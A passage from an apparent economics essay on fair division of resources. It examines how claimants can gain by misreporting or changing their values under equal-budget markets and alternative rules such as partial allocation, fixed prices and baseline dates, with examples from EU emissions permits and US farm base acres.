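Every claimant still gets at least the floor, the utility of an equal split, in these equilibria. A claimant can guarantee itself that much by acting on its original values, and in equilibrium it can't do better by acting differently. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) shows that, for linear values, Nash welfare is still at least half of what honesty would produce when every claimant picks its best misreport. Adsul and colleagues had already shown that such an equilibrium always exists.

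### A wide range of equilibria

The equilibrium at 0.366 assumes claimants can adjust only their exponents. If they can act on a much wider range of preferences, many more outcomes are possible. Safra (1983), in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, summarizes the main results, beginning with Leonid Hurwicz's 1979 theorem about two people trading two resources.

The theorem applies to an equal-budget market if we treat each claimant as starting with half of everything and then trading. Hurwicz proved that the equilibria are exactly the divisions the two claimants can reach by trading at a single price, with neither trading more than it truly wants to at that price. On a graph, these divisions form a lens with the starting point at one tip and the honest outcome at the other.

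In the running example, the lens includes the honest outcome, where both claimants have 0.570, and the outcome with no trade, where both have 0.5. There can be no trade if each claims that the two resources are useful to it only in equal amounts, because each then insists on keeping exactly half of both, whatever the other claims. Lopsided outcomes lie in between. The best one for the first claimant gives it 0.592 and the second 0.531, the same result as when the first makes its best change and the second does nothing. So even when both claimants are strategic, one of them may end up with the whole advantage, and the theorem does not determine which.

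In 1982, Yoshihiko Otani and Joseph Sicilian extended Hurwicz's results to more resources or more people, though Safra noted that the general case was still unclear.

The range of equilibria need not shrink as the market grows. Thomson proved that with any number of copies of Hurwicz's two traders, every division in the original lens remains an equilibrium, with all copies of the same trader getting the same bundle. In these equilibria, the claimants report preferences that make total demand and total supply almost equal over a range of prices, so one claimant can move the price as much as it could with only two traders.

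This is consistent with Postlewaite and Roberts, who showed that a claimant in a large replicated market gains little by misreporting if everyone else is honest. Thomson argues that many small misreports can add up. Once others have distorted their preferences, prices may become more sensitive to each claimant, which gives each one a reason to distort further. In the resulting equilibria, a claimant that went back to reporting honestly would lose substantially.

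It is unclear how much this should worry an arranger. Thomson's equilibria require all the claimants to fit their demand at every price to everyone else's, and claimants who start out honest have no obvious way to get there. A liar with enough information and computing power might manage this, but it is harder to believe that many groups could really acquire such precisely matched tastes. Safra also proved that large markets have equilibria close to the honest outcome, so the bad equilibria are not inevitable.

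### How other rules can lead to equal budgets

If claimants behave strategically, rules that respond to the intensity of preferences can produce the same divisions as an equal-budget market. Sobel proved this in 1981 for two claimants under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. Each claimant chooses what utility function to present, as long as it is increasing and not risk-loving. Any division that an equal-budget market could produce for the claimants' real utilities is then an equilibrium outcome. (In Sobel's version of the market, nobody may ask for more of a resource than exists.)

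The equilibrium strategies, as Kıbrıs explains them, are surprisingly simple. Each claimant pretends to value the resources in proportion to their market-clearing prices. In the running example both prices are 1/2, so both claimants say that a unit of x is worth exactly as much to them as a unit of y. The argument that this is an equilibrium has three steps:

1. The bargaining rule gives each claimant at least half the utility it says it would get from having everything. The second claimant says it cares only about the total of x and y, and there are two units altogether, so it must get at least one.
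2. Whatever the first claimant says, it can therefore get at most one unit in total. At prices of 1/2, that is exactly what its budget would buy in the market.
3. The best such bundle by its real values is 1/4 of x and 3/4 of y, its market bundle. It can get this by also saying that it values the resources equally. Many divisions are then tied, and a tie-breaking procedure lets the claimants settle on the one they both really prefer.

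The same argument applies to the second claimant. Both have lied, but the outcome is what honest claimants would get in an equal-budget market, and each has a utility of 0.570.

Sobel's later paper, *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves a similar result for any number of claimants. Its rule scales each claimant's utility to run from zero to one and maximizes the sum, much like Armstrong's proposal in the first section. Equal-budget outcomes for the real utilities are again equilibria, and under some further conditions they are the only equilibria in which nobody randomizes.

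These theorems give some support to equal budgets. An arranger who prefers a rule based on intensity of preference can't count on getting the divisions it would produce if claimants were honest. If strategic claimants will end up with an equal-budget division anyway, it seems simpler to run an equal-budget market from the start, so that they don't have to pretend.

But this support is limited, because the claimants must know a lot about each other's real values to know which prices to imitate, and they must settle on this equilibrium when there may be others. Running the market directly doesn't guarantee the honest outcome either. In the running example, two claimants who adjust their exponents end up at 0.553. They could reach 0.570 in that market too if both claimed to value x and y equally, because prices would then stay at 1/2 whatever either of them did alone. So even under the rules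 that Sobel studied, strategic behavior does not single out equal budgets as fair or stable.

The budgets in Sobel's theorems are equal because the rules and starting points treat the claimants alike. Kıbrıs extended the 1981 result to people who start with different resources and keep them if bargaining fails. The corresponding equilibria are then market outcomes in which each person's budget is the value of what they started with, so someone who starts with three quarters of everything has three times the other person's budget.

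The theorems also apply much better to lies than to real changes of values. A claimant that lies by saying x and y are equally good still knows which mix it prefers and can propose that mix during tie-breaking. A claimant that really came to value them equally would be just as happy with 3/4 of x and 1/4 of y, which is worth only about 0.33 by its original values.

### Sincere claimants among strategic ones

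In many divisions, some claimants will adapt and others won't. A religious community, for example, may refuse to misstate its beliefs and be unable to change them. Velez (2015), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market*, studied such a mixture in a market for indivisible objects and money. The strategic participants take advantage of the sincere ones. Without explicit agreement, they coordinate on the equal-budget outcomes for everyone's real preferences that are best for themselves, meaning that any other such outcome that is better for one of them is worse for another.

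The sincere participants have some protection, since they usually do better than the minimum they could guarantee themselves. The running example shows something similar for divisible resources. If one claimant adapts to 0.366 while the other keeps its original values, the one that keeps its values gets 0.541. This is 5 percent less than it would get if both were sincere, but 8 percent more than from an equal split.

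## Can the price effect be removed, and at what cost?

An arranger can remove the price effect by dividing each resource equally among the n claimants instead of using prices, because nobody's values then affect anyone's bundle.

The equal split loses more utility when tastes differ more. Suppose ten claimants share ten resources and each cares about a different one. A market would give each claimant all of the resource it cares about, while the equal split gives it only a tenth. In the running example, where the two claimants' tastes partly overlap, the equal split does more harm than the manipulation it prevents. Each claimant loses 12 percent of the utility it would have in an honest market under the equal split, but only 3 percent in a market where both adapt their values.

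### When claims are interchangeable

An equal split loses no efficiency if there is only one resource and every claimant regards its units as equivalent. Barrels of oil from the same tank are interchangeable, and so are shares in a fund. Swapping one unit for another can't make anyone better off, so there is no benefit in basing the split on preferences.

Units that look alike may still differ in where they are, when they become available, or what they are good for. The nearer of two identical galaxies can be reached sooner, which matters to a claimant in a hurry but may not matter to a patient one. A unit of electricity at noon is not equivalent to one at midnight for somebody who can't store it. A farmer would find a hectare of hillside worse than a hectare of plain, while a claimant that wants to leave land alone would find them equally good.

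Pooling can hide the differences between galaxies for a while. If a fund owns all the galaxies and gives every shareholder the same fraction of the total output, the shares are interchangeable even though the galaxies are not. But if shareholders want to withdraw galaxies and use them in their own ways, someone has to decide who gets which, and the arranger again has to choose between equal parts and prices.

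### Trading after an equal split

When tastes differ, an equal split leaves the claimants with reasons to trade. Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, points out that people will look for further trades if a rule is inefficient, and that expecting those trades could change how they behave under the rule. An arranger who relies on an equal split must therefore either prevent later trade or consider its effects.

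If the claimants start with identical bundles and trade at market-clearing prices, they all have the same income, because identical bundles are worth the same at any prices. The result is again the equal-budget market, including its price effect.

In the running example, each claimant would start with half of x and half of y. If both act on their original values, the first sells a quarter of a unit of x for a quarter of a unit of y. If the first instead acts on its best exponent for x, 5/12, it sells only a seventh of a unit of x but gets a fifth of a unit of y, so it gains as a monopolist does, by selling less at a better price. It ends up with 5/14 of x and 7/10 of y, the same as in the market with tokens.

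### Why everyone should start with the same bundle

The gain can be much larger if the claimants start with different assets, even when those assets seem to be worth the same. Suppose the first claimant starts with 90 percent of x and 10 percent of y, and the second with the reverse. If both act on their original values, x and y have the same price, so the two holdings are worth the same, and trade again gives each claimant a utility of 0.570.

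But the first claimant now does best to act on an exponent of 3/4. It sells only a fifth of a unit of x and gets three units of y per unit of x. It ends up with 0.7 of each resource and a utility of 0.7, a gain of 23 percent instead of 3.8 percent. The second claimant is left with 0.3 of each and a utility of 0.3.

The difference comes from who owns what. A higher price for x raises all incomes equally when everyone holds the same bundle, but it mainly raises the first claimant's income when that claimant owns most of the x. The second claimant is also less protected in that case, because if it refuses to trade, it keeps holdings worth only about 0.17 to it, compared with 0.5 for an equal split.

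The tenfold gain in Polak's earlier example, where each claimant owned all of one resource, is an extreme case. Such gains have no upper limit, because they grow as the second claimant cares less about the first claimant's resource.

Some of Polak's other examples depend less on anyone's change of values. In one, both claimants need x and y in equal amounts, and each owns nearly all of one resource. Almost any prices clear this market. The first claimant's utility can be close to zero or as high as a half, depending on which of these prices the arranger chooses, even though the claimant always states its real preferences.

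For two claimants with Cobb-Douglas values and two resources, Polak shows that the limit for fixed budgets, about 44.5 percent, applies again as long as each claimant starts with some of both resources. In the three-resource example that exceeds this limit, the claimant owns 99 percent of one resource and 1 percent of each of the others. An arranger who expects trade should therefore give everyone the same fraction of every resource rather than different assets with the same price.

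### Keeping only part of the market bundle

Another approach keeps the market but makes each claimant pay for its effect on the others. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, call their version the partial allocation mechanism. It applies when doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and with equal budgets it works as follows:

1. The arranger calculates the equal-budget market division from the claimants' stated values.
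2. For each claimant i, the arranger also calculates the division that the others would get if i did not exist.
3. Claimant i keeps a fraction fᵢ of every resource in its market bundle, where fᵢ is the product of the others' utilities with i present, divided by the product of their utilities without i.
4. The arranger discards the rest.

In the running example, the second claimant would own everything and have a utility of 1 if the first did not exist. With the first present, its utility is 0.570. The first claimant therefore keeps 57 percent of its market bundle, and its utility falls from 0.570 to 0.325. The same happens to the second claimant.

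The rule is truthful because each claimant's final utility rises with the others' utilities. That final utility is the worth of the claimant's market bundle, multiplied by the product of the others' utilities and divided by a number the claimant can't influence. Each claimant therefore wants the arranger to choose the division with the largest product of everyone's utilities, with its own utility measured by its original values. The arranger will choose that division if the claimant acts on those values.

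If the first claimant in the running example acts on an exponent of 5/12, its market bundle rises in value from 0.570 to 0.592. But the second claimant's utility falls to 0.531, so the first keeps only 53 percent of its bundle, and its final utility drops from 0.325 to about 0.314.

Cole and colleagues compare the discarded resources to payments in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where each bidder pays for the harm its presence does to the others. Here the claimants give up resources instead of money. Cole and colleagues also prove that the outcome is envy-free for linear values and for strict complements.

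### How much the rule throws away

With equal budgets, each claimant keeps at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the value of its market bundle. This follows from a limit on how much the others would gain if one claimant disappeared and they divided everything again. The original division maximizes the product of utilities, so no move away from it can make the claimants' percentage changes in utility add up to more than zero. The missing claimant loses 100 percent, so the others' gains add up to at most 100 percent.

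A claimant keeps the smallest fraction when these gains are spread evenly, with each of the other claimants gaining 1/(n−1). That fraction is (1−1/n)^(n−1), which is 1/2 for two claimants and 4/9 for three, and approaches 1/e as the number of claimants grows.

This worst case occurs with a single resource, where an equal split would have been truthful and efficient. The table below compares the rules for two claimants. The numbers are fractions of the utility that each claimant would get from owning everything.

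| What the two claimants divide | Equal-budget market | Equal split | Partial allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resource | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| x and y in the running example | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Near and far stars, opposite tastes | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

When two claimants do equally well in the market, partial allocation beats an equal split only if the market gives each of them more than about 71 percent of the value they would get from owning everything. Partial allocation therefore suits claimants who want very different things.

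The claimant with the smaller budget may lose a larger fraction of its market bundle. If claimants with 300 and 100 tokens share a single resource, the first keeps 63 percent of its bundle and the second keeps 42 percent.

The arranger must also be able to leave the discarded resources unused. After the division, every claimant would like to share them out. If the claimants expect this sharing, each has to consider how its stated values affect the amount discarded, and the proof of truthfulness no longer works.

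### Could a truthful rule waste less?

Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule for n claimants can guarantee every claimant more than (n+1)/(2n) of the value of its market bundle, even if all values are linear. This limit is three quarters for two claimants and approaches a half as the number of claimants grows.

The argument for two claimants is roughly as follows. There are 2,002 plots of land. Each claimant values a different favorite plot at 2,001 and every other plot at 1. In the market, each gets its favorite and 1,000 ordinary plots, for a utility of 3,001.

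Now suppose the first claimant pretends to value all the plots equally. The market would then give it every plot except the second claimant's favorite. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of the market value must give it about ρ of these 2,001 plots. The arranger can't tell which of them the claimant really prefers, so we can choose as its real favorite a plot of which it gets at least ρ. By its original values, its bundle is worth about 4,001ρ.

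A truthful rule must give each of the two claimants at least that much when that claimant is honest. But they can't both have more than 3,001, because the market division is efficient. So ρ can't be much higher than three quarters.

Truthful rules can do better when claimants far outnumber resources. Cole and colleagues' second rule, for linear values and equal budgets, gives each claimant one token and starts every price at one token. The arranger then raises the prices of resources that too many claimants want, until each claimant can spend its whole token on a single resource that gives it the most value per token. A claimant that spends its token on a resource priced at 50 tokens gets a fiftieth of it.

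If every resource would cost at least k tokens in the ordinary market, each claimant gets at least k/(k+1) of the value of its market bundle. With k = 50, that is 98 percent. Cole and colleagues had in mind cases like the privatization in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, when over 90 percent of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The rule is much less useful for two large blocs, because all the resources together cost only two tokens.

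### Tolerating some manipulation

An arranger can discard less by accepting that claimants will still gain a little from changing their values. Bei and colleagues do this by taking the fraction that each claimant keeps under partial allocation and raising it to a power c between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0 lets everyone keep their whole market bundle, and setting it to 1 gives partial allocation.

The incentive ratio is provably at most 2^(1−c), and each claimant provably gets at least e^(−c) of the value of its market bundle. With c = 1/2, the limit on a claimant's gain falls from 100 percent to 41 percent, and each claimant is guaranteed 61 percent of its market bundle's value. In the running example, this setting reduces the first claimant's best gain from 3.8 percent to about 1 percent, but both claimants lose a quarter of their utility.

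There may be rules with a better trade-off. Bei and colleagues show only that a rule without randomness whose incentive ratio is at most 2^(1−c) can't guarantee more than 2^(−c) of the market value. With c = 1/2, a rule whose incentive ratio is at most about 1.41 can't guarantee more than about 71 percent.

Partial allocation also assumes that the arranger knows where one resource ends and another begins. Suppose two claimants divide a strip of land two kilometers long. The first wants only the stretch between 0.5 and 1 kilometer from the western end, and the second values the whole strip equally. If the first claimant is honest, its market bundle is the stretch it wants, and it keeps three quarters of that stretch. If it instead claims to value the whole first kilometer equally, its market bundle is that kilometer, and it keeps half. If the arranger always discards the western part of a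 bundle, the claimant then keeps the entire stretch it wanted, a third more than if it had been honest.

With many claimants, this kind of lie can multiply a claimant's utility by about 1.44. Bei and colleagues prove that the factor never exceeds e, or about 2.72. If the rule discards a randomly placed part, no claimant can raise its expected utility by lying.

For two claimants dividing land, they also propose a rule that discards nothing. It has these steps:

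1. For each claimant, the arranger finds the point that divides the strip into two parts of equal value to that claimant.
2. The claimant whose point is farther west gets everything west of its point, and the other claimant gets everything east of its own.
3. The arranger cuts the land between the two points so that the western claimant values both parts equally. It gets one part, and the other claimant gets whichever part it prefers.

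Each claimant gets at least half of the strip's value by its own standards, so neither envies the other. The incentive ratio is 4/3, compared with at least 3/2 for the market. Suppose the strip is one kilometer long, the first claimant wants only the western half, and the second values every meter equally. If both are honest, the first gets the western 375 meters, three quarters of what it wants. If the first claims to value every meter equally, it gets all 500 meters it wants.

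Lowering the ratio reduces efficiency. If one claimant mainly wants the two ends of the strip and the other mainly wants the middle, both may have the same halfway point. The rule then cuts the strip in half, although each could have had nearly everything it wanted. The approach also doesn't extend to larger groups if each claimant must receive a single connected piece. Bei and colleagues prove that the incentive ratio of any envy-free rule then grows in proportion to the number of claimants.

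### Trading at prices fixed in advance

The price effect also disappears if the arranger fixes the prices before hearing anyone's preferences. Each claimant starts with an equal share and says how much it wants to trade at those prices. If buyers and sellers want to trade different amounts, the arranger rations the side that wants to trade more.

Whether sellers can gain by exaggerating depends on the method of rationing. Suppose three sellers want to sell 1, 4 and 6 units, but the buyers want only 7. If the arranger reduced every offer by the same percentage, the second seller could sell more by claiming to want to sell 8. Under the uniform rule, the arranger sets a common cap of 3, so the sellers sell 1, 3 and 3 units. The second seller can't raise the cap by exaggerating, and asking to sell less than 3 would hurt it.

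In the running example, a fixed price of one unit of y for one unit of x leads to the honest market outcome. Each claimant gets a utility of 0.570, and neither can gain by changing values. But the arranger has to guess this price correctly. If a unit of x costs two units of y, the first claimant wants to sell about 0.31 of a unit of x, but the second wants to buy only 0.06, so they trade 0.06 and get utilities of 0.572 and 0.508, respectively. If a unit of x costs more than three units of y, both claimants want to sell x, so they don't trade at all.

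An arranger might try to improve the guess by looking at what the claimants want to trade. *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) describes the limits of this approach when there are two resources. The arranger can list up to n−1 prices in advance and choose among them according to how many claimants would want to buy or sell at each price.

The choice can't depend on how much claimants want to trade, because they could then exaggerate or understate their demand to get a better price. Jackson and Barbera (1995) prove in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that truthful trading rules must work in this general way, allowing trade only in proportions set in advance. Their theorem covers rules that discard nothing, treat claimants alike and never force anyone to accept a bad trade. It also requires that no claimant can change what others get without changing its own bundle.

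Jackson and Barbera also show that these rules remain inefficient however many claimants there are. Fixed prices are worse than a market in this respect, because in a market the gain from moving prices usually shrinks as more claimants join. Fixed prices make the most sense when there are few claimants and the arranger already has a good idea of the right price.

When there are many claimants, the arranger can prevent each claimant's preferences from affecting the prices it trades at. *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) divides the claimants into two groups of about equal size, and each group trades at prices calculated from the other group's preferences.

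The two groups' trades won't balance exactly, so one additional claimant has to absorb the difference. Small fees on the others' trades make it likely that this claimant won't lose. Córdoba and Hammond show that as the number of claimants grows, the outcome for everyone else approaches the market outcome, and the probability that anyone can gain by misreporting goes to zero. But a bloc with members in both groups could still gain, because its members in each group would help set the prices for its members in the other.

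### Proxies that adapt for the claimants

If claimants will adapt their values anyway, the arranger could do it for them. Each claimant would tell a proxy its original values. The proxies would work out which values each client would want to act on, given what the other proxies are doing, and the arranger would run the market using those values. In the running example, each proxy would settle on a value of 0.366 for the resource its client values less, and each claimant would get 0.553.

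A claimant can still gain by changing its values, because the other claimants' proxies will respond to the change. Each proxy already makes every profitable change, but only given what the others are expected to do. Suppose the first claimant gives its proxy an exponent on x of 0.34 instead of 0.25. The proxy then acts on about 0.45, and the second claimant's proxy responds by moving from 0.366 to 0.338. The first claimant's utility rises from 0.553 to 0.557.

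That gain is less than 1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent without proxies, but it isn't zero. To remove it, the arranger can keep each proxy from seeing the other claimants' reports, so that it knows only its own client's values and what others are likely to want. A claimant then can't expect to gain by misleading its proxy, which already makes the best choice for it with the information available. Economists call this idea the revelation principle. Hiding the reports makes honesty the best choice on average, but it doesn't recover what the claimants lose when all the proxies try to move prices.

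### Why no rule does everything

Every method so far wastes something or leaves people some reason to change their values, and a series of theorems shows that this is unavoidable. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two people trade two resources, no rule can be efficient and truthful while leaving each person at least as well off as without trade. As Tierney recounts in the 2016 paper, later authors dropped the last condition and found that any efficient and truthful rule for two people is dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets everything.

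Very few possible preferences are enough to cause the problem. *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Exchange on a Finite Set of Cobb-Douglas Utility Functions* considers two claimants who may each have one of three sets of exponents on the two resources: (2/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2) or (1/3, 2/3). No rule for these cases is efficient, truthful and symmetric. When there is one unit of each resource, a short calculation shows why:

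1. If both claimants have the same exponents, efficiency and symmetry require an equal split, which gives each a utility of 0.5.
2. Suppose the first claimant has exponents (1/2, 1/2) and the second has (2/3, 1/3). The first could imitate the second and get an equal split, so a truthful rule must give it a utility of at least 0.5. The least it can get in an efficient division is then about 0.422 of x and 0.593 of y.
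3. Now suppose the first claimant's real exponents are (1/3, 2/3). It could get at least the bundle in step 2 by pretending to have (1/2, 1/2), and that bundle is worth 0.5293 to it. A truthful rule must therefore give it at least 0.5293.
4. By the same argument with the resources exchanged, the second claimant must also get at least 0.5293. But an efficient division of the resources gives each of them (1/3, 2/3) of its less and more valued resource, which is worth only 0.5291. They can't both do better than that.

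The margin is tiny, but it rules out every possible rule.

Knowing roughly what the claimants want doesn't help the arranger. Momi (2013), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb–Douglas preferences*, shows that for two claimants with Cobb-Douglas values, any efficient and truthful rule is still dictatorial, even if the arranger knows their exponents to within a very small margin. For linear values, Cho and Thomson prove in *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences* that no efficient and truthful rule guarantees claimants with the same preferences the same utility.

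With more than two claimants, an efficient and truthful rule doesn't have to favor the same one every time, but it is hardly fairer. Momi (2018), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with local preference domains*, proves that if there are at least as many resources as claimants, any such rule gives everything to one claimant, though which one may depend on the stated preferences. The proof covers preferences that rank bundles the same way at every scale, and it again holds even if the arranger already knows them almost exactly. Whether the same is true when claimants outnumber resources is an open question.

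*Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees* (Serizawa and Weymark, 2002) proves a related result for a wider range of preferences, that no efficient and truthful rule can guarantee everyone even a small minimum bundle. An arranger who wants to protect claimants from getting almost nothing therefore has to accept either some waste or some opportunities for manipulation.

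These theorems require that nobody can gain anything by lying, under any combination of preferences. Tierney (2016) studies how often such gains are possible when people trade one good for money and everyone would have some money left after trading at market prices. Under any efficient rule with voluntary trade, every combination of preferences in this class has others arbitrarily close to it at which somebody could gain by lying. Opportunities to gain are therefore widespread, though the result doesn't show how large the gains are.

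Tierney nevertheless thinks that truthfulness is too strict a requirement, because manipulating a rule takes information and planning, and people often won't bother. That is a good reason to tolerate small gains from manipulation in an ordinary market. It is less convincing when a few large blocs are dividing galaxies, since even a 1 percent gain could then justify a great deal of planning.

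## Does fixing shares at an earlier date stop the gain?

The rules described so far use the claimants' values at the time of the division. An arranger could instead use facts from an earlier day, the baseline date, so that nothing a claimant changes afterwards affects what it gets. Governments often divide things this way. India allocates seats in parliament to its states by the 1971 census, and the United States pays farmers largely according to what they planted in the early 1980s.

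### What a date can freeze

A baseline date can freeze the list of claimants, the size of each claimant's budget, or the preferences the arranger uses to calculate prices.

Freezing the list of claimants stops a claimant from splitting in two to collect a second budget. Freezing the budgets matters when they depend on something that changes, such as membership or power. For example, a movement that recruits a million people after the freeze date gets no extra tokens for them.

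Neither of these removes the price effect. In the running example, both budgets stay at 1/2, and the first claimant still gains 3.8 percent by changing its exponent on x from 1/4 to 5/12. To prevent this, the arranger has to freeze preferences too, by calculating the market division from the values the claimants had on the baseline date. The first claimant then gets 1/4 of x and 3/4 of y, even if its preferences change later.

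### What frozen preferences cost

People also change their values because of arguments or experience, with no thought of gaining anything. Suppose the first claimant sincerely comes to share the second's exponents, 3/4 on x and 1/4 on y. By its new values, its frozen bundle is worth

(1/4)^(3/4) · (3/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.329.

If the arranger ran the market again, each claimant would get half of everything, worth 0.5. So the first claimant now has less than the floor and envies the second, whose bundle it values at 0.570.

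Trade recovers a little of the loss. When the market clears, one unit of x trades for three units of y, and the first claimant ends up with 3/8 of each resource. The table shows each claimant's utility, measured by its current values.

| | First claimant | Second claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's values change | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| First changes, frozen bundles | 0.329 | 0.570 |
| First changes, frozen bundles with trade | 0.375 | 0.625 |
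| First changes, market runs again | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The second claimant has a reason to prefer the freeze. Its values have stayed the same, and a new market would reduce its utility by 12 percent because someone else's values changed.

Allowing trade does not bring back the strategic gain as long as everyone else still has the values on record. The frozen division is efficient by those values, so any trade that made one claimant better off by its original values would make another claimant worse off, and that claimant would refuse. Once some claimants have sincerely changed their values, there are gains from trade to compete for, and the price effect returns. In the third row of the table, the first claimant could raise its utility from 0.375 to about 0.389 by acting on an exponent of 0.58 on x instead of its new exponent of 3/4. The protection therefore weakens as the claimants' real values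 move away from the recorded ones.

### Announcing the date in advance

A baseline date works only if the claimants could not change their values strategically before it or had no motive to. An announced future date gives them a motive, and it can be worse than having no date. If the arranger promises to record everyone's preferences on January 1, the first claimant can change its exponent to 5/12 in December, receive a bundle worth 0.592 by its original values, and change back in January.

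An agent that can restore its old values afterwards also avoids the risk of using its larger share for the wrong things. In the earlier example with n plots of land, a claimant could really lose interest in plot 1 on the day of the record, get it while giving up almost nothing in return, and regain interest the next day. With ten claimants, it would have 1.9 plots instead of one.

The arranger can discourage strategic changes of values by averaging each claimant's preferences over several years. A claimant then has to live with its altered values, and make decisions by them, for longer to shift the average by the same amount.

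European cement companies faced a similar incentive under the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which requires a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide a plant emits. From 2013, plants received free permits in proportion to their output in a period ending in 2010, which companies could no longer change. But another rule cut a plant's permits by half if its output in the previous year had fallen below half of its historical level, with larger cuts below a quarter and a tenth. The EU adopted this rule in 2011, so companies knew that their output in 2012 would affect their permits for 2013.

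*EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a plant that used to make a million tons a year of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and now has demand for 400,000. By making another 100,000 tons, the plant keeps free permits worth 3.25 million euros, while the permits to cover the extra emissions cost 0.72 million. The company gains overall unless its other losses from making and disposing of the extra clinker exceed 2.53 million euros.

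The researchers compared the output of 246 plants with an estimate of what they would have made without the thresholds. The published version (Branger and colleagues, 2015) puts the excess in 2012 at 6.4 million tons of clinker, or 5 percent of EU output. This figure depends heavily on the estimate of output without the thresholds, which is hard to make for a year when cement consumption fell by 13 percent. But executives confirmed the practice in interviews. Companies moved production between plants, exported clinker, or put more of it into their cement than they needed to.

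So a record that nobody could alter gave little protection once the rule also depended on later output. The thresholds also reduced the free allocation by only 4 percent, whereas allocating permits in direct proportion to output would have reduced it by 32 percent.

Anticipation can also reduce fishing. Lawson and Smith (2023), in *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch*, found that fishing on the high seas rose before some catch limits took effect and fell before others. These limits applied to the total catch, so the study does not show whether individual boats were trying to build a catch record that would earn them larger quotas.

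### Establishing the past

Using a past date avoids these problems, but someone then has to find out what was true on that date. This is laborious but possible for crops. Domel, a reporter for the Texas Farm Bureau, describes how officials did what they called a "history dig" to find out what farms had planted between 2019 and 2023.

Facts about values are harder to establish. An arranger could probably find out whether a church existed in a given year, and might estimate its membership, but few churches have recorded how much forest they would give up for a hectare of wetland. If a claimant has Cobb-Douglas values, its old accounts would reveal its exponents. For most other claimants, accounts show only what they chose at the prices and incomes of the time. If the arranger has to ask claimants what they used to want, the first claimant in the running example can say that its exponent on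 x was always 5/12, and gain its 3.8 percent without changing its values.

The choice of date is also open to manipulation, because each claimant will argue for the period that suits it best. The European rule for cement avoided some of this argument by using each plant's median output for either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher.

### Expecting another reset

A past date stops protecting the division if claimants expect it to be reset to a newer one. Suppose a claimant that changes its values loses C while it waits and gains G if the date is reset. If the probability of a reset is q, the change is worthwhile on average when qG is greater than C. With a 40 percent chance of a reset, the gain must be more than two and a half times the loss.

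Farmers in Iowa and Mississippi gave about that probability in a 2005 survey on American farm payments. The government calculates these payments from a farm's "base acres", a record of past plantings, so that farmers can respond to the market without losing payments. Most of today's base acres go back to plantings between 1981 and 1985 (Coppess 2026, *Off-Base, Part 4*). But Congress has reopened the record several times. A 2002 law let owners update it using their 1998–2001 plantings, and a 2014 law let them reallocate their base acres among crops using their 2009–2012 plantings. A 2025 law adds up to 30 million acres based on 2019–2023 plantings.

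Each of these periods had ended before the law passed, so farmers could not respond to an announcement. They could still act on a guess that an update was coming, and each update makes another seem more likely. USDA's *Changes to Agriculture Risk Coverage, Price Loss Coverage, and Dairy Margin Coverage* (2026) describes the latest addition as a "one-time opportunity", but farmers have little reason to take that as a promise about future Congresses.

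The latest update also carries little risk for a farmer who counts on updates. Farms that planted more than their existing base acres can get more base acres, and farms that planted less keep what they have. Turner (2026), in *Estimated Additional Base Acres Under OBBBA for Crop Year 2026*, estimates that about 39.9 million acres qualify. Because the update is limited to 30 million acres, each eligible farm would get about three quarters of the acreage it qualifies for.

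The survey reported in Hendricks and Sumner's *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply* also asked farmers whether they had changed their plantings in anticipation of an update. About 4 percent of farmers in Iowa said they had, as did about 10 percent of soybean farmers and 16 percent of cotton farmers in Mississippi. Owners had to wait until 2014 for the update.

Hendricks and Sumner then modeled how much the hope of an update would change planting in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana. With a 50 percent chance of an update and low crop prices, farmers would plant 1.5 percent more corn and 1.8 percent fewer soybeans. With high prices, when the government pays less, both effects would be under 1 percent. These figures come from simulations because nobody can observe what the same farmers would have planted without the hope of an update.

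The effects are small mainly because farmers who plant an acre with corn to improve their record can't plant it with soybeans, which would also have earned base acres. An earlier model that considered only corn had found an increase of up to 6.25 percent. A similar tradeoff would limit the gain if budgets depended on membership and each person could belong to only one movement, because anyone who joined a movement to increase its budget would reduce another's.

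In Hendricks and Sumner's model, a farmer who is nearly certain of an update in the next farm law also expects another in the law after that, which would wipe out the advantage of preparing for the first. The incentive to prepare therefore grows more slowly than the probability of an update.

Research on pollution permits suggests that even constant resets can be harmless. In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Lange and Böhringer (2003) found that when the total number of permits is fixed, an optimal rule can give each company new permits in proportion to its previous emissions, plus an amount it can't influence. Every company then has the same extra incentive to pollute, but because the total is fixed, this only raises the price of permits until the higher price offsets the incentive. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* allows for companies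 entering and leaving the industry, and concludes that a moving base year works much like a fixed one.

Changes of values can leave both claimants worse off even when their effects on prices cancel. In the running example, each claimant lost 3 percent of its utility when both adapted.

### What happens once the shares are really fixed

In 1994, regulators in Los Angeles fixed and published how many permits to emit nitrogen oxides each of 392 facilities would get throughout a program that ran to 2010. A facility that polluted more would not get more permits. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, asked whether larger allocations led facilities to pollute more.

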